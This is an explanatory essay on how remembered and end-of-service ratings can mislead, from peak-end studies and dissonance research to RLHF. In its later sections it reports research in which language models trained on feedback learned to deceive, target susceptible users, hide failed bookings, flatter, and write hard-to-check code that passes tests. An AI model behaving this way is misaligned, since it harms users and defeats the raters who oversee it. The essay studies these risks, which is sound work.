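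Suppose a patient rates her discomfort once a minute during a procedure, and her ratings are 2, 5, 8 and 7. They sum to 22, and the peak-end average is (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5. If the doctor adds two milder minutes, rated 4 and 2, the sum rises to 28 but the peak-end average falls to (8 + 2)/2 = 5. The patient would remember the longer procedure as less unpleasant, although it adds two minutes of discomfort to the shorter one.

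Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe an earlier study in which people saw series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by someone else. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The peak and final ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and duration for another 3%.

The rule also worked for experiences that people had themselves. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues summarize, participants watched sixteen short films, half of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. The peak-end average of the ratings participants gave while watching correlated at 0.77 with their overall ratings of the pleasant films and at 0.69 for the unpleasant ones, where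 1 would be a perfect match. After the researchers controlled for the peak-end average, the correlations between duration and overall ratings were close to zero.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

In the best-known test of the rule, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. In one, theRS water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, the students used their other hand and spent 60 seconds at 14°C, then another 30 while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C, which is still unpleasant but hurts less. Half of them did the longer trial first. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer one. In a repeat of the experiment without ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 chose it.

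The preference for the longer trial came from the students whose pain had eased. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 14 during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, so their peak-end averages were similar for both trials, and only five chose the longer one.

On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but this hardly affected their choice. After choosing, they also tended to say that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. This was false, and some may have said it to justify their choice. In unpublished experiments, people who saw descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students simply picked the memory they disliked less, and that this was a mistake.

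In a 1996 study that *Back to Bentham?* also summarizes, Redelmeier and Kahneman asked patients at a Toronto hospital to report their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and later to rate the total pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average but varied widely. The overall rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with duration. The doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic also had almost nothing to do with how long the procedure had taken, so replacing the patient with an expert observer wouldn't have solved the problem.

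In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested whether a milder ending would make patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or an extended one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Nobody told the patients which version they were having.

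| Measure | Ordinary procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the final three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

From these figures, the peak-end average fell from 5.3 to 4.85, close to the half-point fall in remembered discomfort, while average pain fell by only 0.2. But when Redelmeier and colleagues compared individual patients, average pain predicted the memory better (a correlation of 0.56) than the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). The length of the procedure again predicted very little (0.10).

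The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people can prefer more pain to less. Multiplying average pain by length gives about 99 for the ordinary procedure and 97 for the extended one, so the extended group, which remembered the procedure more favorably, didn't measurably suffer more. That group reported slightly less pain from the start, probably by chance, and this would have offset the pain of the added minutes.

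### Where the rule holds

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from earlier research and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and later evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The relationship is strong but leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Peak-end scores predicted evaluations better than the first or least intense moment did, but only about as well as the average of all the moments. Duration had essentially no effect.

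Duration neglect therefore has firmer support than the special role of peaks and endings. A person who remembers the average would also misjudge the patient's two procedures, because the milder minutes lower the average discomfort from 5.5 to 4.7. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports similarly mixed results for a demanding mental task, which is closer to working with a chatbot than a colonoscopy is. The average, peak and end each helped predict how much effort people remembered, but the total did not.

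The evidence is weaker for small pleasures. An earlier study had found that children who received a chocolate bar and then some bubblegum were less satisfied than children who received only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to reproduce this in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, average satisfaction was 5.72 out of 7 for people who received a Mars bar and 5.76 for people who received a Mars bar and then a lollipop. The data were twelve times as likely if there was no peak-end effect as if there was one. But the participants hadn't eaten the sweets when they gave their ratings, so there was hardly any experience to remember. Mah and Bernstein also cite studies that found little or no effect for holidays and enjoyable meals.

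The effect also weakens with time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which peaks and endings predicted people's evaluations at first but lost their influence between three and seven weeks later. After that, people relied more on their general knowledge of that kind of event. It also cites a study in which people rated whole days. People's average feeling over the day, weighted by how long each part lasted, predicted these ratings best, and endings hardly mattered.

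The wording of the question can also make a difference. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in their everyday lives. Peaks and endings had too much influence on how people later judged their well-being, but the size of that influence depended on whether the question was general or specific. Presentation also matters, at least when people judge an episode from a description. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, found that people neglected duration when they saw lists of numbers but not when they saw graphs.

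### What a system would learn from remembered ratings

Suppose an AI system guides people through an unpleasant task, such as disputing a bill, and gets more reward when they remember less discomfort. If the system changes nothing, the task causes the same four minutes of discomfort as the patient's procedure. The table compares some changes the system could make.

| Change | Discomfort in each minute | Sum | Average | Peak-end average |
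|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 5, 8, 7 | 22 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Removes the first two minutes | 8, 7 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Eases the worst minute | 2, 5, 7, 7 | 21 | 5.3 | 7 |
| Adds two mild minutes in the middle | 2, 5, 4, 2, 8, 7 | 28 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Adds two mild minutes at the end | 2, 5, 8, 7, 4, 2 | 28 | 4.7 | 5 |

Removing the first two minutes spares the user the most discomfort, but it doesn't increase the system's reward under the peak-end rule. If she remembers the average, it lowers the reward, because the remaining minutes are the worst ones. Adding two mild minutes at the end makes the task worse for her, but it gives the system the highest reward under the peak-end rule and ties for the highest if she remembers the average. This result therefore doesn't depend on which of the two describes memory better.

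To maximize later approval of a pleasant experience, the system should aim for a single high point. If a user enjoys each minute of a ten-minute conversation at 7 out of 10, her enjoyment adds up to 70, and by the peak-end rule she remembers the conversation as a 7. If she enjoys nine minutes at 3 and the last at 10, the total is only 37, but she remembers the conversation as a 10, because the last minute is both the peak and the end. The system could achieve this by saving its most useful answer for the end or by finishing with lavish praise. It wouldn't need to change what she wants or tell her anything false, and it would have no reason to save her time.

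These predictions come from studies of how people rate experiences, none of which trained a system on the ratings. The prediction about the high point is less certain because the results for small pleasures were weaker. Waiting two months to ask people for ratings might reduce the system's reward for a good ending, but if people then answer from their general idea of the product, the system would gain by improving that idea instead.

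Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then multiplying the two answers. If the patient knew her true average, this would recover the sums of 22 and 28. If she gave the peak-end average instead, both procedures would score 30 (4 × 7.5 for the shorter, 6 × 5 for the longer), so adding the mild ending would no longer be rewarded, though it still wouldn't count as harm. Ratings collected during the experience avoid this problem, and several studies found that giving them has little or no effect on the later overall rating. But they are harder to collect, and a system trained on them could still learn to please people from moment to moment.

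### Whether a better memory is worth more discomfort

Doctors have reason to care about patients' memories of pain, even inaccurate ones, because an unpleasant memory is itself a harm and because patients act on their memories. Redelmeier and colleagues cite research in which about 20% of women who refused mammography gave the pain of earlier examinations as their only reason. A colonoscopy can help prevent deaths from cancer, so a patient who returns because she remembers her last one as bearable may be better off.

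The trial supports this defence only modestly. The difference between return rates of 53% and 48% could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' history, their reason for having the procedure and whether it had found anything abnormal. After this adjustment, the extended procedure raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%. Among patients otherwise unlikely to return, 43% came back after the extended procedure and 32% after the ordinary one. That is one extra return for every nine patients given the extended procedure, though not all of these patients needed another colonoscopy.

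The added discomfort was small but real. Three minutes at a pain of 1.7 come to about 5, compared with nearly 100 for the whole procedure. In ordinary care, the stronger objection is about consent, because patients can't refuse pain they don't know about. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that patients would probably consider extra pain without immediate medical benefit a significant decision, so a doctor who adds it without telling them is unacceptably paternalistic. Telling them might spoil the effect, though nobody has tested this.

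Asking patients which procedure they prefer doesn't settle the matter either. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few would agree in advance to more pain just for a better memory, but that most who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. They doubt that there is a simple answer to which preference should count. The conflict resembles the disagreement between initial and final Alice, except that the patients' values needn't have changed. If someone chooses the longer procedure because she mistakenly thinks it hurt less overall, her mistake is a reason to give her later preference less weight.

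Beyond the rating, the doctor aims to find cancer early, and can check whether the milder ending helps with that and drop it if it doesn't. A system rewarded only for the remembered rating would keep adding the two mild minutes whether or not they helped the patient. It would also prefer them to easing the worst minute, for example with more anaesthetic, because easing that minute improves the peak-end average by only 0.5, while the longer ending improves it by 2.5.

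## Approval that the treatment itself produces

A doctor can make the end of a colonoscopy milder so that the patient remembers the procedure as less unpleasant. People can also come to approve of what happened to them without anyone intending it. Dana, who turned down a promotion on an assistant's advice, might rate that advice more highly a year later simply because she took it and has had to live with the result. Approval that exists because the approved treatment produced it can be called self-fulfilling endorsement.

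### Justifying a choice or an effort

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I turned that job down" and "that job was a good one". Dana can't change having turned it down, so the easier way to feel better is to think less of the job. In the standard experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two of them and then rate them again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

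Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that the ratings can move apart even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone's true ratings of two posters are 5.5 and 4.5 out of 10. The ratings she gives vary from day to day, and at first she gives both posters a 5. When she has to choose, she will probably take the one she likes more. If her second ratings match her true ones, they will be a point apart, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that choosing had changed her preferences.

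Chen and Risen's objection has survived, with qualifications. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the mathematical proof behind it is incorrect as stated, but recovered a more limited form of the result. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) accepted that the paradigm's flaw was serious and complained that researchers kept publishing studies that ignored it.

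The best reply is an experiment in which the choice can't reveal a preference. Sharot (2010) used "blind" choices, in which participants believed they were choosing but weren't. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reports that their preferences still shifted afterwards. Johansson (2013) also found that choices affect later preferences, using choice blindness, a technique in which experimenters secretly swap what someone picked and the person often fails to notice. So choosing probably changes what people like, but the older experiments can't show by how much.

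People also seem to value things more after suffering for them. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills recruited 63 women students for a discussion group on the psychology of sex. To get in, a third had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. Another third read five milder words, and the rest joined without a test. All of them then listened to the same recorded discussion of animal behaviour, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The women rated the discussion and its participants on 17 scales from 0 to 15.

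The women who had gone through the severe test gave an average total of 195.3 points, compared with 171.1 after the mild test and 166.7 after none. The published subtotals for the women who took no test add up to 170.1, so one of the figures must be wrong, but the gap is large either way. Aronson and Mills assigned the tests at random, so the severe-test group can't have been keener to join from the start. Their explanation is that a woman can dismiss a mild embarrassment, but that after a severe one, thinking well of the group is easier.

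Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether they were also rewarded for completing it. Dissonance theory suggests that a reward would matter, because it gives people another reason for having gone through with the initiation.

### Getting used to things and accepting what is final

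People's feelings about a change fade as they make sense of it and get used to it, a process called adaptation. *Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reports that people fail to foresee how quickly they will recover, especially from bad events. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) summarizes an experiment in which people received negative feedback about their personality from either a computer or a clinician. The computer's feedback upset them less, presumably because a machine's opinion is easier to dismiss. Others who only predicted their reactions expected to be equally upset in both cases.

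A late survey can therefore miss real harm. If bad advice lowers someone's satisfaction with her life from 7 to 3, and it has climbed back to 6 a year later, a survey then picks up only a quarter of the original drop, and she may honestly answer that things turned out all right.

People adapt more readily to what they can't undo. Gilbert and Ebert tested this by asking students to rank nine art posters and then offering them a choice between the two they had ranked third and fourth. After choosing, the students learned whether they could exchange the poster during the following month. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students whose choice was final had moved their poster up by an average of 0.71 places. The 15 who could still exchange it had moved theirs down by 0.07. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had chosen in the same way before learning which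 group they were in.

The groups were small and the difference only just reached statistical significance. But a similar experiment with photographs that students had taken and printed themselves showed the same pattern, and the gap remained about six days after the chance to exchange them had expired. People don't seem to expect this effect. Students asked to predict their later rankings predicted no difference, and when Gilbert and Ebert described both versions of the poster study to another 89 students, 66.3% preferred the one that allowed exchanges.

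An AI system trained on later approval could therefore earn more of it by making its users' decisions harder to reverse. It might steer a customer towards a shop that takes no returns, or encourage Dana to refuse the promotion in a way that rules out asking for it again. The gain is probably modest, because a shift of less than one place between two posters that someone liked almost equally wouldn't be enough to make a customer approve of a television that lacks the one feature she needed.

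### Judging a decision by its result

Knowing the result can also distort a later judgment, often toward blame. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know what happened, that it was more predictable than it was. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who learned how a little-known historical conflict had ended judged that ending more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated a doctor's decision to operate as better if the patient survived than if he died, although the information about the risks was the same.

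Suppose a financial assistant can recommend a savings account that reliably earns $100, or an investment with a 70% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 30% chance of losing $200. The investment earns $640 on average, and the customer can easily afford the loss. Savers rate the advice 4 out of 5 and investors who gain rate it 5. If those who lose money rate it 1, because the loss now looks foreseeable, the average rating for recommending the investment is

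0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8.

The assistant would learn to recommend the savings account. If the people who lost money recognized that the investment had been a good bet and gave it a 3, the average would be 4.4 and the assistant would recommend the investment. Collecting more ratings evens out the luck but doesn't remove the bias. Hindsight feedback has this drawback even when every consequence shown to the evaluator is accurate.

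### Patients admitted against their will

Involuntary psychiatric admission is a more serious test of imposed treatment than a poster or a dull recording. The psychiatrist Alan Stone's "thank you" theory holds that patients who refuse hospital treatment will later be grateful that doctors overruled them. Whether such approval would justify overruling them is a separate moral question, but researchers have studied how often patients later approve.

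Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 patients at two American hospitals within two days of admission and again some weeks after discharge (*Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, 1999). About a third had been admitted involuntarily. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues asked involuntary patients in 11 European countries to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and counted scores above 5 as approval (*Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*). Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu interviewed involuntary patients at two South African hospitals at discharge (*Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, 2023).

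| Study | Whose later view | Number who answered | Said it was needed or right | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Patients who had said on admission that they didn't need hospital | 64 | 52% | 48% |
| Priebe and colleagues | Involuntary patients, three months after admission | 1,613 | 63% | 37% |
| Shozi and colleagues | Involuntary patients, at discharge | 131 | 62% | 38% |

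Of the 198 patients in Gardner and colleagues' study who had said on admission that they needed to be in hospital, only nine (5%) later said that they hadn't. But among patients who had been committed involuntarily and had denied needing hospital, the group the theory is about, 61% still denied it at the second interview.

In the European study, the 37% includes the 11% who chose the midpoint, so just over a quarter thought their admission more wrong than right. Approval ranged from 46% to 86% between countries, and differences in diagnosis or symptom severity didn't explain the range. Overall approval had risen from 55% at one month, but it doesn't necessarily keep rising. In a linked English study, approval was 50% after three months in 20 of the hospitals, and 40% after a year across the whole sample.

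Many patients did not take part in the follow-up. Gardner and colleagues reached 62% of their patients a second time. Priebe and colleagues first interviewed 2,326 patients, only half of those eligible, and reached 69% of the 2,326 again. Approval among the 2,326 would be 44% if all the lost patients disapproved and 74% if they all approved. Both extremes are unlikely, because the lost patients resembled the others in the few characteristics that the researchers had recorded. In the English study, only 396 of 1,570 eligible patients answered after a year.

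Patients who accept that they needed treatment aren't always grateful for it. In South Africa, 62% of patients said their stay had been necessary, but only 37% said they were pleased about the admission. Gardner and colleagues' patients felt just as coerced looking back as they had on admission, and they didn't think the process had been any fairer. This counts against the idea that a better mood had made all their answers more positive. Many patients in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* acknowledged that inpatient care had been necessary but still viewed it negatively.

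Effort justification explains these results poorly, because it suggests that the harshest admissions should get the most approval. Among Gardner and colleagues' patients who had denied needing hospital, 44% of those who felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 72% of those who didn't. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that, in ten European countries, 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission after three months, compared with 64.6% of those who had not. Perhaps people feel less need to justify an ordeal that somebody else chose for them; Aronson and Mills's students, by contrast, could have declined the embarrassing test.

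Some patients may approve of their treatment because they can judge better once they have recovered. In *Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (2009), patients who regained the capacity to make treatment decisions were more likely to approve of their treatment. Shozi and colleagues found that 69% of patients with good insight into their illness felt relieved about their admission, against 40% of those with poor insight. But their insight questionnaire includes a question about whether the stay was necessary, so disagreeing with the doctors about this lowers a patient's insight score.

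None of these studies compared treated patients with similar untreated people, so they can't separate recovery from adaptation. They do show that a large minority of patients still objects, and in some small groups almost everyone does. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia, and none thought the whole admission had been necessary.

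### Why an objection is better evidence than approval

If a treatment tends to make people approve of it, their approval is weak evidence that the treatment was good. An objection is stronger evidence that it was bad, because the person objects despite that tendency.

Suppose half of all treatments are good, by some standard that doesn't depend on what patients say afterwards. If the treatment had no influence on their judgment, 85% of patients would approve of a good one and 15% of a bad one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a treatment was good, given that the patient approves:

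P(good | approves) = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 85%.

If she objects, the probability is 15%. Now suppose the treatment itself causes half of the patients who would otherwise have objected to approve, whether it was good or bad. Approval rises to 92.5% for good treatments and 57.5% for bad ones, and objections fall to 7.5% and 42.5%.

| Would-be objectors won over | Chance the treatment was good if the patient approves | Chance it was good if she objects |
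|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 15% |
| Half | 62% | 15% |
| Nine in ten | 52% | 15% |

The last column stays the same because winning people over reduces both groups of objectors by the same proportion. But approval becomes almost useless as evidence, since nearly everyone approves of whatever happened to them.

The result depends on good and bad treatments winning over the same share of would-be objectors. If bad treatments won over three quarters of them and good treatments still won over half, a treatment that drew an objection would have a 26% chance of being good. This could happen if people work harder to justify worse experiences. Objections would also be weaker evidence of a bad treatment if people often objected to good ones, for instance because of bad luck or resentment at how staff had treated them. An AI system trained to avoid objections would learn to win over the users who had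 reason to object.

Objections also become rarer. If half of patients would have objected and treatment leads nine in ten of them to approve, only 5% still object, so a survey that misses a few of the unhappiest patients can lose most of its useful evidence.

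## Ratings at the end of a conversation or service

Many human services collect ratings at or near the end. Universities survey students in the last weeks of a course, and clinics survey patients after a visit. Researchers had compared such ratings with later results in teaching and medicine well before chatbots had a thumbs-up button.

### Students and their professors

Students usually choose their professors, so a popular professor may attract better students. Scott Carrell and James West avoided this problem in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010) by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. All students in a course take the same exams and must later take more advanced courses. Carrell and West used records of more than 10,000 students to measure how each professor affected results in the introductory course and in later ones.

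In calculus, professors who raised scores in the introductory course got better ratings, but their students did worse in the advanced courses. Less experienced professors tended to raise introductory scores more, while students of more experienced professors tended to do better in the advanced courses. The effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised scores in the introductory course by about 0.05 standard deviations.

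In *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (2014), Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari report a similar result from Bocconi University in Milan, which had also assigned students at random. Professors whose students did best in later courses tended to get lower ratings. The researchers suggest that students rate how much they enjoyed a course, and that good teaching demands effort that many would rather avoid. In line with this, ratings agreed better with later results in classes with many high-ability students, and students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days.

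Neither study observed the teaching itself, so a demanding professor's students may have understood the material better or just learned to work harder.

Other research has been more favourable to student ratings. A 1981 review by Peter Cohen found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and scores on an exam shared by all sections of a course. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez reanalysed this research in 2017 and concluded that the correlation came largely from small studies and was close to zero in the larger ones. But even a correlation of 0.43 would be compatible with the Air Force results, because there too the better-rated professors raised scores in their own course, and their students did worse only in the next one.

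### Patients and their doctors

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults to compare the quarter of patients who were most satisfied with their doctors and the quarter who were least satisfied. In the following year, the most satisfied patients were less likely to visit an emergency department but more likely to be admitted to hospital, and their care cost 8.8% more. Among the 36,428 people for whom the researchers could check death records, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of about four years (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

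One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need, some of which do harm. Another is that people in failing health see their doctors more often and become attached to them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health and earlier use of care. When they also excluded people in poor health or with three or more chronic diseases, the difference in risk rose to 44%. This result counts against the second explanation, but a survey can't record everything about a person's health, and nobody assigned these patients to their doctors at random.

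Studies of other kinds of care have found the opposite. Seth Glickman and colleagues reported in 2010 that American hospitals with more satisfied heart-attack patients had lower death rates. In a 2013 review of 55 studies, Cathal Doyle and colleagues mostly found that patients reported better experiences where care was safer and more effective. Patients can presumably tell more easily whether staff are attentive than whether a scan was necessary. The distinction became more important in late 2012, when Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began to base a small part of hospitals' payments on patient surveys.

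### From a thumbs-up to a new model

A professor can ignore her ratings, but a language model trained on ratings changes in whatever way raises them. Suppose a user sends a message x, the model gives a reply y, and the user taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer collects many such ratings and fits a preference model r, for instance so that

P(thumbs-up | x, y) = σ(r(x, y)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as before. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher under r, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is

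π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ).

The formula multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score, so small differences in approval can have large effects. Suppose 60% of users approve of a model's honest reply and 70% approve of its flattering one, and the model at first gives the flattering reply 5% of the time.

| Strength of the penalty, λ | How often the new model flatters | Share of replies users approve of |
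|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 60.5% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 68.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 70.0% |

The developer sees approval rise by up to 9.5 points but can't tell from the ratings that flattery caused the rise. The developer then releases the new model to users, and their ratings start the next round. If users rate whole conversations, the developer also can't tell which reply earned the approval, and by the peak-end rule the last reply may have a disproportionate effect on the rating.

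### How close this comes to scoring by final preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF with the final-preference objective because people judge a reply after reading it. If the reply is the whole interaction, the person is in state θ₀ before reading it and in state θ_H when she rates it. A model can therefore raise its rating by winning her over with flattery or an air of authority, or by hiding information from her.

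But they also list RLHF as an example of a different objective, which looks only one step ahead and scores that step by the person's state when it begins. The two objectives disagree about Bob, because over a single step only his final preferences favour showing him conspiracy theories. Real raters answer after reading, so the comparison with final preferences seems better for a single reply. RLHF is more short-sighted over a long conversation if users rate each reply separately and training credits each rating only to the reply it follows. A reply that slowly makes a user easier to please then gets no credit for that user's later ratings.

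The comparison with final preferences fits less well when the raters are paid annotators. An annotator reading the replies that soothed Alice has no worries of his own about his health for them to ease. He may find the replies kind or irresponsible, but they don't change how he eats. Training then rewards replies that persuade a bystander, which may not be the ones that would change a user. The model also usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

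Annotators often compare two replies, which removes the incentive described earlier to make people more generous with their scores. The person in that example gave higher scores once influenced, but she preferred inaction both before and after. If she sees both options side by side, she judges them in the same state and picks inaction. A system then gains from influencing her only if that changes which option she prefers. The incentive to make her more generous remains when she gives a thumbs-up to a single reply.

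Short exchanges also leave little time to change anyone deeply. A single reply can give someone a false belief about a television, but changes in who ChatGPT users wanted to confide in appeared over a month. The preference model is built from past ratings, so a system isn't rewarded for changing its users until the developer collects new ratings.

### A model that learns which users to mislead

Developers who train on ratings from their own users lose some of these protections. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round they trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then collected new ones.

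| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip, when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful act the user is unsure about | Having done it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
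| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users reward such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognize them and encourage them to take drugs, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The susceptible users' background text described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could also learn to tell users apart by other differences.

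This kind of harm barely changes the average rating. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of caution 30% of the time. The other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of caution 70% of the time. Cautioning everyone gets 69.2% approval, encouraging everyone gets 11.6%, and encouraging only the susceptible users gets 70.4%. Training favours the last policy, but a developer watching the average would see it rise only 1.2 points above the result of cautioning everyone.

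Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples from safety training did little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. The filter was less likely to catch this behaviour.

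Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as it had before training. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's test scores but left most of its harmful behaviour in place.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows that training can find and exploit a weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are. It also offers little evidence that models learn to change people's preferences. In three of the four tasks, the model exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see. It benefited from a change in the user only in the advice task, where the user did something harmful, enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant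 increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

### Raters who approve of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had human raters judge a model's work on two tasks: answering a question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare the raters' approval with correctness. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, paid them more for accurate judgments, and didn't tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

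| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading but passed the few simple tests that raters tried.

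Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why they did worse. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, accuracy improved and raters were misled far less often, so the imperfect training signal is the likely cause.

The time limits probably made raters easier to mislead. They had three minutes to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which few people can read that fast. But most chatbot users spend even less time checking a reply, so the limits may be realistic. The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, because training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human ratings. The test results matched raters' judgments almost as well as the raters' judgments matched each other.

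These raters had no personal stake in the answers, and nothing suggests that their standards changed. They approved of wrong answers because they believed them, and seeing the right answer before rating would have shown them their mistake. RLHS relies on the same idea when it shows evaluators what the customer bought.

### How people rate an AI that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how AI models respond when people ask who was right in a personal dispute, a question that often has no agreed right answer. They first tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post chosen, the community had answered yes. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

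In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit community. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the difference a sycophantic AI made.

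| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in its competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

Before publishing the work in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants. They reported that the eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

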